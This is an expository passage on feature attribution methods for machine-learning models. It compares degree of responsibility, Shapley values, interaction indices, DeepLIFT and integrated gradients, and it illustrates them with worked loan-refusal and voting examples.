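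Counting changes ignores how large or how likely they are. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If the first voter can split her votes evenly, that one change makes the second voter decisive, so the second scores 1/2. That seems far too high for a vote that almost never matters. The paper proposes specifying which situations the model allows. If the first voter had to cast all her votes together, the second could never be decisive and would score 0. This gives the right order of importance, but only because the modeller has already decided which changes are realistic.

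Engineers have found the score useful despite this. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study crashes by a simulated self-driving car on a track with obstacles. They look for a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces a crash. Checking every combination takes too long in complex cases, so they estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility and use the estimates to guide the search.

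## How Shapley values divide credit between sufficient features

Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, but Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output for our applicant and its output for the baseline. With the baseline customer we have used so far, Shapley values give low income and high debts 1/2 each under all three loan rules, whether the refusal needed both grounds or only one.

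### The formula and the axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as part of the theory of cooperative games, in which players can form groups, called coalitions, and each coalition can earn a certain amount. The formula divides what all the players earn together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare a model's output to the cost of a service that several customers share. The features correspond to the customers, and the attributions to their bills.

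To apply the formula, we need a coalition value for every set of features. This is the model's output when the features in the set have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. We then put the features in some order, start from the baseline, and switch them to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when we switch it. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

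If *v*(*S*) is the coalition value of a set *S*, and there are *n* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in output when we add *i* to *S*. With two features, *S* is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of 1/2.

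The usual argument for this formula is that no other method satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) calls intuitively appealing:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the whole difference between the actual output and the baseline output.
- *Symmetry*: two features that would make the same change to every coalition get the same score.
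- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets 0. Some writers call this the dummy axiom.
- *Additivity*: if one model's output is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The proof starts from *unanimity games*, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some chosen set and 0 otherwise. The null player axiom gives 0 to everyone outside the chosen set. Symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally among the members, so each member of a set of five gets 1/5. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) explains that every other game is a unique combination of unanimity games. Additivity therefore fixes the scores for all of them.

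The same steps work for the loan rule. The joint rule is a unanimity game, because a refusal needs both grounds, so income and debts each get 1/2. The two-check rule computes *L* + *D* − *LD* and the joint rule computes *LD*. Their sum is *L* + *D*, which is also the sum of an income-only rule and a debts-only rule. Income gets 1 under the income-only rule and 0 under the debts-only rule, so by additivity its scores under the two-check and joint rules add up to 1. Since it gets 1/2 under the joint rule, it also gets 1/2 under the two-check rule. The same holds for debts.

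### The loan rule, order by order

The next table shows the same result without the algebra. We start from the baseline customer, to whom neither ground applies, and switch the features to our applicant's values one at a time.

| Rule | Order in which we add the features | Credit to income | Credit to debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-check | Income, then debts | 1 | 0 |
| Two-check | Debts, then income | 0 | 1 |
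| Two-check | **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** |
| Joint | Income, then debts | 0 | 1 |
| Joint | Debts, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Joint | **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

Under the two-check rule, whichever feature we add first gets all the credit. If we lower the income first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and raising the debts then changes nothing. Under the joint rule, the feature we add last gets all the credit, because the lender still approves an applicant with only one of the two problems.

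These orders are part of the calculation and are unrelated to the order in which a program runs its checks. The income-first rule has the same output as the two-check rule for every applicant, so its scores are also 1/2 and 1/2. The high debts get half the credit even though the program never opened the debt record. We consider in a later section whether restricting the orders can fix this.

With only two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its credit when added first and its credit when added last. The first measures whether the feature was enough by itself, and the second is its but-for score. Under the two-check rule, each ground scores 1 for being enough and 0 on the but-for test. Under the joint rule these scores are reversed, so each ground's Shapley value is 1/2 under both rules.

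Suppose the lender adds a third ground for refusal, a recent default, and our applicant has one. Each ground now gets 1/3, whether any one is enough for refusal or all three are needed. If any one is enough, low income is just as sufficient as before, but its score has fallen from 1/2 under the two-check rule to 1/3.

### Duality

The two rules get the same scores because they are *duals*. To construct the dual of a game, we give each coalition the total for all the players, minus what the players outside the coalition could earn without it:

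*d*(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* ∖ *S*)

Here *N* is the set of all players, and *N* ∖ *S* is the set of players outside *S*. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) explains the idea in terms of votes. A coalition wins in the original game if it can pass a proposal, and it wins in the dual if it can block one, meaning that everyone else together would fail to pass it.

For the loan rule, a set of grounds wins in the original game if it is enough for a refusal. It wins in the dual if correcting every ground in the set would get the applicant approved. Under the two-check rule, the applicant is approved only if both the income and the debts are corrected. So the dual gives 0 to each ground alone and 1 to the pair, the same coalition values as the joint rule. Abe proves more generally that if any one member of a group is enough to win in one game, every member of that group is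 needed to win in the dual.

A game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. When we add the features in some order, the credit income gets in the dual equals the credit it would get in the original game with the order reversed. The Shapley value averages over every order, and reversing every order gives the same set of orders, so the two averages are equal.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) points out that some other methods that average over orders lack this property. For example, if the order with income first had three times the weight of the order with debts first, income would get 3/4 under the two-check rule and 1/4 under the joint rule. The equal scores depend on giving each order the same weight as its reverse.

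Abe treats the property as a separate axiom, *self-duality*, and uses it to replace part of another axiom in a proof about voting power. The requirement is sensible there because a committee member who can pass proposals and one who can block them both have power, and we may want a single measure that covers both. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because the original game represents whether a ground was enough for the refusal, while its dual represents whether correcting that ground would have changed the decision.

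### Shares of a vote

Chockler and Halpern's elections show how a fixed total changes the scores. For the baseline, we suppose all 11 people voted for the loser. We then switch the winner's supporters to their actual votes, one at a time. The winner needs six votes, so the sixth person switched gets all the credit.

In a vote of 11 to 0, each person is sixth in 1/11 of the orders and so gets 1/11. In a vote of 6 to 5, only six people differ from the baseline, and each is sixth among them in 1/6 of the orders, so each gets 1/6. The five who voted for the loser are null players and get 0. In general, if the winner has *m* votes, each person who voted for the winner gets 1/*m*.

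| Result | Shapley value of each winning voter | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 9–2 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| 7–4 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| 6–5 | 1/6 | 1 |

Both scores rise as the vote gets closer. The Shapley value nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom because fewer people share the same credit. The degree of responsibility rises sixfold because fewer other people would have to change sides before one vote became decisive. A score of 1/6 can therefore mean a decisive vote if it is a Shapley value, or one of 11 votes in a landslide if it is a degree of responsibility.

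Chockler and Halpern remark that, when a vote is unanimous, we might describe the cause of the win as "diffuse". A Shapley value of 1/11 for each voter fits that description well. Shapley values suit a 6 to 5 vote less well, because any one of the six voters in the majority could have stopped the win, yet each still gets only 1/6.

Degree of responsibility and Shapley value agree whenever any one of several grounds is enough for the outcome. With three such grounds, the outcome depends on one of them only if the other two are removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, the same as its Shapley value. The measures differ when the outcome needs all three grounds, because each has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/3.

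The Shapley-Shubik power index, a related measure from 1954, applies Shapley's formula to a voting rule before anyone has voted. Under majority rule, it gives each of 11 equal voters 1/11, whatever the result. The calculation above starts from the actual votes, so the losing side gets nothing.

### When the baseline is a population

A fixed baseline compares an applicant with one customer, but most software compares an applicant with many. Let *p* be the probability that a customer has a low income and *q* the probability that a customer has high debts, and suppose these are independent. To compute the *interventional Shapley value*, we fill in missing features with values drawn from the population, regardless of the features we already know. *Conditional Shapley values*, which a later section covers, can give different answers when features are correlated.

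Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version of this method that draws a baseline customer at random, calculates the Shapley values against that customer, and averages the results. There are only four kinds of customer under the loan rule, so we can do the whole calculation for our applicant's low income.

| Baseline customer | Probability | Income's score, two-check rule | Income's score, joint rule |
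|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ground | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High debts only | (1 − *p*)*q* | 0 | 1 |
| Low income only | *p*(1 − *q*) | 0 | 0 |
| Both grounds | *pq* | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ only in the second row, where the baseline customer already has one of the grounds. As in the first section, there is no credit to divide under the two-check rule, while the other ground gets all the credit under the joint rule.

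If we multiply each score by its probability and add the results, the low income gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/2 under the two-check rule. Under the joint rule, it gets a further (1 − *p*)*q*, for a total of (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*)/2. Swapping *p* and *q* gives the scores for high debts. If *p* and *q* are both 0, every customer is free of both grounds, and each feature again gets 1/2.

Suppose that only 10% of customers have low incomes but 90% have high debts, so *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9:

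| Rule | Average output | Score for low income | Score for high debts | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-check | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Joint | 0.09 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.91 |

Under the joint rule, the rarer ground gets most of the credit. Nearly everyone has high debts, so low income usually distinguishes our applicant from an approved customer. Under the two-check rule, the grounds get equal scores however rare or common they are, because only customers with neither ground contribute to the scores, and our applicant differs from them in both respects.

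The scores of 0.045 are small because the lender refuses 91% of customers anyway. An applicant could easily misread them to mean that neither ground mattered much, although each was enough for a refusal on its own.

The 1,000 applicants from the first section are a less extreme case, with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1. Under the two-check rule, each ground scores 0.36. Under the joint rule, low income scores 0.44 and high debts score 0.54.

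Replacing the fixed baseline with a population therefore makes the two rules distinguishable, but only to someone who knows the base rates and sees the raw scores. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, each ground scores 0.125 under the two-check rule and 0.375 under the joint rule. A lender that converts the scores to percentages will report 50% for each ground under either rule.

These calculations all use Shapley's formula, and each satisfies his axioms for the coalition values it uses, but the axioms do not determine which coalition values to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because so many different choices are in use, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason to prefer any particular set of scores. That seems right about the choice of baseline, but once we choose the all-clear customer as the baseline, the uniqueness result still explains why the split is even.

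### The interaction index

A single extra number can tell the two rules apart. The *interaction index* for two features measures whether they do more together than they do separately:

*I* = *v*(*L*, *D*) − *v*(*L*) − *v*(*D*) + *v*(∅)

The last term is the output when neither feature has its actual value. With the all-clear baseline, the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the two-check rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the joint rule. A negative value means that each ground makes the other less important, and a positive value means that each depends on the other for its effect. An index of 0 means that their effects add together.

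The index also equals a feature's credit when we add it last minus its credit when we add it first, a difference that the Shapley value averages away. With two features, we can recover every coalition value from the Shapley values and the index together. For example, the effect of income alone is its Shapley value minus half the index, which is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 under the two-check rule and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 under the joint rule.

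The index keeps the same sign after the change to a population. It becomes −(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) under the two-check rule and +(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) under the joint rule. If 10% of customers have low incomes and 90% have high debts, the values are −0.09 and +0.09. Their signs still distinguish the rules, but a lender that left out small numbers might not report them.

With more than two features, we calculate the same quantity for each pair and average it over the possible sets of other features. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave the general definition in 1999. Each pair has an index of −1/2 if any one of three grounds is enough for a refusal, and +1/2 if the refusal needs all three.

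Pairwise interactions can miss how a rule combines features. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least two of three problems. Before we add the third problem, each pair has an interaction of +1, because both are needed for a refusal. After we add it, the interaction is −1, because either member of the pair is now enough. The average is 0. Each feature also has a Shapley value of 1/3, so a report of Shapley values and pairwise interactions would look the same as one for a risk score that adds 1/3 for each problem, and only a three-way interaction would distinguish them.

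The number of scores also grows quickly. Ten features have 45 pairs, so a report with both kinds of score would contain 55 numbers. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* notes that a game with *n* players has 2^*n* − 1 independent values. That is only three for the loan rule but more than a million for a model with 20 features, so a complete account of a large model is not practical. A lender can still report a few large interactions among the features it names, and a letter that names four features would need at most six.

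### Does causal credit have a fixed total?

The but-for scores satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom, but they fail efficiency because they add up to 0 under the two-check rule and 2 under the joint rule. Scoring each feature by what it does alone gives totals of 2 and 0 instead. The case for 1/2 therefore depends on whether the credit for an outcome has a fixed total.

Sundararajan and Najmi say we can see efficiency as part of how we frame the attribution problem, since the aim is to distribute the whole difference in output. This is reasonable if we have already decided to divide the difference, but it gives no reason to think that causes contribute amounts that add up to it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* states that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", and few of the theories in the previous section would lead us to expect a fixed total.

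The biologist Richard Lewontin made a well-known objection to this kind of division in 1974, when he criticized attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. Genes and environment work together in the second way. The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the point in 1988 by comparing such cases with forces in physics. When two forces act on an object, each contributes to its acceleration, and the contributions add up. But when causes interact, there may be no fact about how much each contributed.

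Suppose a lender's risk score adds 0.6 for a low income and 0.4 for high debts. Each feature adds the same amount in every order, so no averaging is needed, and the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are hard to dispute. The joint loan rule, however, has only the term *LD*, which depends on both features. Shapley values divide that term equally because of the symmetry axiom, although nothing in the rule assigns half of it to income.

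Lewontin also warned that statistical methods for dividing variation among its sources give results that hold only for the population under study. The same is true of the shares we calculated for the joint rule. High debts scored 0.54 with one set of base rates and 0.055 with the other, although the applicant, the rule and the decision did not change.

Some philosophers have nevertheless defended degrees of causation. In 2009, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed basing them on the NESS test, by comparing how often different factors are necessary elements of sufficient sets. A simple version counts those sets for each factor and divides by the total for all factors. Under either rule, each ground is a necessary element of exactly one sufficient set, so each gets 1/2. This gives the even split some support from a theory of causation, but dividing by the total makes the scores add up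 to 1, which is the assumption in question.

Alex Kaiserman's 2018 survey of degrees of causation separates measures based on difference-making from measures based on the idea that causes are jointly sufficient for their effects. A fixed total has little appeal on a difference-making view, because an outcome can depend completely on each of several factors, as it does under the joint rule. A fixed total is more natural if causes jointly produce an effect, since we can then think of each as supplying part of what the effect required. But that idea supports a total of 1 only for the joint rule. Under the two-check rule, each ground supplied everything a refusal required, so we could just as well say that each deserves full credit.

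A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were meant to divide credit fairly, not to measure causal strength, and that a division can be fair even if some contributors were redundant. Suppose two plumbers repair a leak together, and either could have done it alone. Paying each half the fee seems fair, although the customer needed only one of them. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes a similar distinction for collections of AI models. It proves that a model can have a positive Shapley value even when a mixture of the other models could reproduce its behaviour exactly. It concludes that Shapley values are suitable for sharing rewards but not for finding models that an operator could remove without loss.

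This is a good defence of the formula in its original setting. It helps less with loan decisions because an applicant's income and debts, unlike the plumbers, have no claim to a share, so giving high debts a score of 0 isn't unfair to them. If we stop treating the scores as measures of causal strength, we need another reason to show them to an applicant, such as their use in ranking the features the lender relied on.

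### The charge that irrelevant features get credit

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that Shapley values as usually calculated for models can give credit to features that had no bearing on the output and none to a feature that guaranteed it. Their main target is SHAP, a popular program that estimates Shapley values using a model's average output as the coalition value. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame this choice of coalition value, not Shapley's formula.

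They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if their actual values guarantee the output whatever values the other features have, and it is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. This is close to the NESS test, but it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a simple example with two features. We want to explain the output in the bottom row:

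| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever feature 1 has the value 1, the output is 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. It rises to 1 if we fix only feature 1 and to 5/4 if we fix only feature 2. Feature 1 therefore adds 1/4 when added first and subtracts 1/4 when added second, so it scores 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 when added first and nothing when added second, so it scores 1/4.

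The calculation is correct, and the scores make sense because learning the value of feature 2 raises our expectation of the output from 3/4 to 5/4. But someone who sees a 0 next to feature 1 will probably conclude that it played no part, when it determined the output by itself. A fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem. If we use the top row as the baseline, feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 1, so the irrelevant feature still gets the higher score.

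*The Explanation Game* has an example closer to the joint rule. The model has four features, and the first two form the only minimal sufficient set, so both are necessary for the output. Yet both score 0, while the two irrelevant features score −0.042 and −0.208. On this evidence, a feature can be necessary for an output and still get no credit.

Our loan rules avoid this problem. Low income and high debts are both relevant under every version, and the formulas with *p* and *q* give each a positive score unless everyone in the population has one of the grounds. The critics' examples rely on contributions that cancel out or outputs that move in different directions, whereas each ground here can only make a refusal more likely.

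One remedy is to change the coalition value to 1 if the set of features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, then apply Shapley's formula as usual. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compare SHAP with their own program, nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores. On 11 datasets, they measured how closely the two programs' rankings of the most important features matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ranked features by the original SHAP scores, the average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the two datasets on which they used decision trees, where the averages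 were 0.84 and 0.70. The results show that the choice of coalition value often changes the ranking, but not which ranking is better, since the programs measure different things.

Marques-Silva continued the group's criticism in a July 2026 talk, calling rigorous explanation with SHAP and two other popular tools "a myth".

The correction does not change the even split. Under the two-check rule, low income and high debts each guarantee a refusal on their own, so every non-empty set has a value of 1 and each ground scores 1/2. Under the joint rule, only the pair guarantees a refusal, and each ground again scores 1/2. These scores do not depend on *p* and *q*, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible applicant, however rare. The correction therefore removes the difference between the rules that appeared when we compared the applicant with a population.

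The 2024 paper also considers a coalition value based on change, which is 1 for a set of features if changing only those features could change the output. Under the two-check rule, each ground alone gets 0 and the pair gets 1, while under the joint rule each ground alone gets 1. Létoffé and colleagues prove, again by duality, that the resulting scores are always the same as those based on guarantees. An applicant who asks which grounds were enough would therefore receive the same two numbers as one who asks which grounds to correct.

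The minimal sufficient sets do differ between the rules. The two-check rule has two, one containing low income and the other containing high debts, while the joint rule has a single set containing both.

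## How gradient methods treat features when one would be enough

A neural network that classifies small images may take 10,000 pixels as features, far too many for exact Shapley values. Researchers often use gradients instead, because a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every feature. On our loan rules, the plain gradient agrees with the but-for test. Methods that correct the plain gradient's faults divide the credit, as Shapley values do, though not always in the same shares.

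### Gradients and very small changes

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. It is in effect a but-for test for very small changes. We ask how much the output would have changed if our applicant's income had been $24,001, rather than whether the lender would have approved the applicant at $45,000.

Under the loan rules as we first wrote them, the output would not have changed. One more dollar leaves the income far below $30,000, so both gradients are 0 even under the joint rule, where each ground was necessary. To get a useful gradient, we need rules whose output changes gradually. Let *x* run from 0 at the baseline income of $45,000 to 1 at the applicant's $24,000, and let *y* run from 0 at debts of $5,000 to 1 at $26,000. The formulas from the truth tables give us a smooth either-ground rule, *x* +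 *y* − *xy*, and a smooth both-grounds rule, *xy*. We can read the output as a probability of refusal, and our applicant is at the point (1, 1).

| Smooth rule | Gradient for income | Gradient for debts | Gradients at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ground: *x* + *y* − *xy* | 1 − *y* | 1 − *x* | 0 and 0 |
| Both grounds: *xy* | *y* | *x* | 1 and 1 |

The last column has the same values as the but-for scores from the first section. With one feature fixed, each formula is linear in the other, so the slope at our applicant's value equals the whole effect of moving that feature back to the baseline.

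Like the but-for scores, gradients need not add up to the change in output. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm whose spending on an imported good is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by its gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

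### Saturation and DeepLIFT

*Saturation* occurs when the output has reached a plateau, so small changes to an input have no effect. Suppose a lender adds up penalty points for low income and high debts and caps the total at 1, which means certain refusal. If *x* and *y* now stand for these points, the output is min(1, *x* + *y*). For an applicant with one point for each problem, both gradients are 0. Removing either problem entirely also leaves the output at 1.

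*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal can both give zero credit to each feature when either would be enough. The gradient also gives zero credit in some cases where removal does not. If the applicant has 0.6 points for each problem, the total of 1.2 is still over the cap, so both gradients are 0 and each problem fails the small-change version of the but-for test. But removing either problem would lower the output to 0.6, so each passes the ordinary but-for test.

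Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a *reference* input, which plays the same role as a baseline. It works back through the network and asks how far each unit has moved from its value on the reference input. The network for the capped sum first computes *h* = max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*) and then outputs 1 − *h*. For the applicant at (1, 1), the calculation runs as follows:

1. At the reference point (0, 0), 1 − *x* − *y* is 1, so *h* is 1 and the output is 0.
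2. At (1, 1), 1 − *x* − *y* is −1. Since *h* cannot go below 0, it is 0 and the output is 1.
3. Each feature lowered 1 − *x* − *y* by 1, for a total fall of 2, but *h* fell by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves each feature's contribution.
4. The output rose by as much as *h* fell, so each feature gets 1/2.

In the third step, a gradient calculation would use the slope of *h* at (1, 1). That slope is 0, so all the credit would disappear.

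Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT on a case of real redundancy. They inserted up to three copies of each of two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, into random DNA sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to detect the patterns. One copy of TAL1 was enough for the label "TAL1 present". When a sequence contained several copies, DeepLIFT spread the pattern's importance across them, much as the Shapley value of each ground fell when the lender added a third.

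Saturation may be less of a problem on other data. On images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradients multiplied by pixel values did about as well as integrated gradients, a method that corrects for saturation. They took this as a sign that saturation was not common with these images.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, a requirement we return to later. Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, starts at the baseline and moves in a straight line to the actual input, changing every feature in proportion. It adds up each feature's gradient along the way:

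IG(*i*) = (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ *f*ᵢ(*b* + *t*(*a* − *b*)) d*t*

Here *a* is the actual input, *b* is the baseline, *f*ᵢ is the gradient for feature *i*, and *t* is the fraction of the path covered. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and we multiply it by how much the feature changes from the baseline to the input.

For the smooth loan rules, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (*t*, *t*). The gradient for income is 1 − *t* under the either-ground rule and *t* under the both-grounds rule:

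| Point on the path | Income's gradient, either ground | Income's gradient, both grounds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (3/4, 3/4) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| **Average over the whole path** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The two debts get the same scores by symmetry. The plain gradient uses only the row for (1, 1), where the rules differ as much as possible. Integrated gradients average over the path, which cancels the difference because the two columns contain the same values in reverse order. Shapley values cancel it in the same way by averaging over the orders in which features are added.

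Integrated gradients use a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sun and Sundararajan prove that this method and Shapley's averaging over orders always agree on a function exactly when each of its terms either involves a single feature or is a product in which no feature appears twice. The capped sum doesn't meet this condition, but both smooth loan rules do, so the two methods agree on them. The importing firm's spending also meets it, and both methods give about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

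### When one sufficient feature is larger

Suppose the applicant has three points for low income and one for high debts. Either alone would be enough for refusal under the cap. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the features are (3*t*, *t*), so the total is 4*t* and reaches the cap when *t* is 1/4. Both gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each averages 1/4 over the path. Income changes by 3 and debts by 1, and multiplying each change by the average gradient gives income 3/4 of the credit and debts 1/4.

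Shapley values give income and debts 1/2 each, as under the two-check rule, because they divide the credit by the order in which features are added. Integrated gradients divide it in proportion to each feature's points, so if the applicant had nine points for income instead of three, the share for debts would fall to 1/10, even though the debts would be unchanged and still sufficient on their own.

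Shapley's formula gives the same 3/4 and 1/4 if we treat the four points as four separate problems, three of them about income. Any one of the four would be enough, so each gets 1/4. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a more general version, which cuts each feature's change into equal steps and averages the credit over every order of the steps. With one step per feature, income and debts get 1/2 each. With two steps per feature, they get 2/3 and 1/3, and the shares approach 3/4 and 1/4 as the steps get smaller.

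In Dyrkolbotn's poisoning case, if Julie gives Bob a lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one, integrated gradients assign 2/3 to Julie and 1/3 to Jane, while Shapley values assign 3/4 and 1/4. Under both methods Jane's share shrinks gradually with her dose, so neither needs a cutoff below which a dose doesn't count. The methods disagree more sharply when both doses are lethal and Julie adds more poison. Jane's integrated gradient then keeps falling, but her Shapley value stays at 1/2. It is hard to see why Julie's surplus poison should make Jane's lethal dose matter less.

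Integrated gradients can also give no credit to a necessary feature. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(*x*, *y*), which is another version of the both-grounds rule, at the point (1, 3). On the straight path *x* is always the smaller of the two, so it gets all the credit, whereas Shapley values again give 1/2 to each. They think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. If we want to know which feature is limiting the output, *x* is the right answer. But without *y* the output would have been 0, so a score of 0 for *y* is misleading as a statement about causes. (Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case, but their own formula gives 1/2 each.)

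The first version of DeepLIFT had the same fault. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which considers positive and negative contributions separately and gives each feature half of the minimum. In the DNA experiment, integrated gradients and the original rule occasionally missed TAL1 for a label that required both patterns, and RevealCancel corrected this.

Near a tie, the scores for min(*x*, *y*) are also unstable. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to *x*, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to *y*. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that such jumps can occur in networks whose functions have the usual sharp bends. For the maximum of two equal features, the straight path runs along the bend, where the gradients do not exist, so the scores are undefined.

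### Other paths

A straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the applicant. Each path defines a *path method*, which adds up the gradients along it. Suppose we raise income from 0 to 3 first and then raise debts from 0 to 1. The capped sum reaches 1 while only income is changing, so income gets all the credit. If we raise debts first, debts get all the credit. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of its credit on these two paths.

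The next table adds a curved path. When income is a fraction *t* of the way to its final value, debts are only *t*² of the way to theirs. Each cell gives the credit for income, then debts.

| Path | Capped sum at (3, 1) | Either ground at (1, 1) | Both grounds at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Income ahead | 0.91, 0.09 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Straight | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
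| Debts first | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average of income first and debts first | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Raising income earlier along the path than the other feature increases income's credit when either feature is enough and reduces it when both are needed. An uneven path can therefore distinguish the two rules, but only by favouring one feature for no reason found in the rule. The top row matches the usual verdict on the income-first program only because we chose that path.

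Some researchers try to choose a path that avoids saturation. *IG2* (2024) builds both its path and its baseline from the model's gradients, which can restore credit to the smaller of two features when the output is their maximum.

### The case for the straight path

One argument for the straight path is that it takes less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations to approximate it. For an image of 10,000 pixels, a single ordering of the pixels in the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the model. The straight path also avoids some strange inputs. With a black image as the baseline, it passes through dimmer copies of the picture, while Shapley values use patchworks of black and normal pixels that may never have appeared in the network's training data.

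This second advantage is weaker for loans. The customer halfway along the straight path has an income of $34,500 and debts of $15,500. The Shapley calculation uses a customer with an income of $24,000 and debts of $5,000, who is no less realistic.

Sundararajan and colleagues also offered a proof that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms, including completeness (called efficiency for Shapley values), and that the straight path is the only one that always treats symmetric features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the first claim is false as stated. Its proof relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, whereas a model's output can fall as a feature increases. They repair the claim by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards their actual values can never lower the output. Every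 method that satisfies the full list is then an average over paths that never turn back, but this includes Shapley values as well as integrated gradients.

The second claim also has a gap, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same actual value and the same baseline. It determines the shares at (1, 1) but doesn't constrain them at (3, 1), so single paths other than the straight one can satisfy it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes the gap by also requiring that scores stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as in a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among single paths that never turn back, only the straight path meets both requirements. Shapley values meet them too, but they average several paths.

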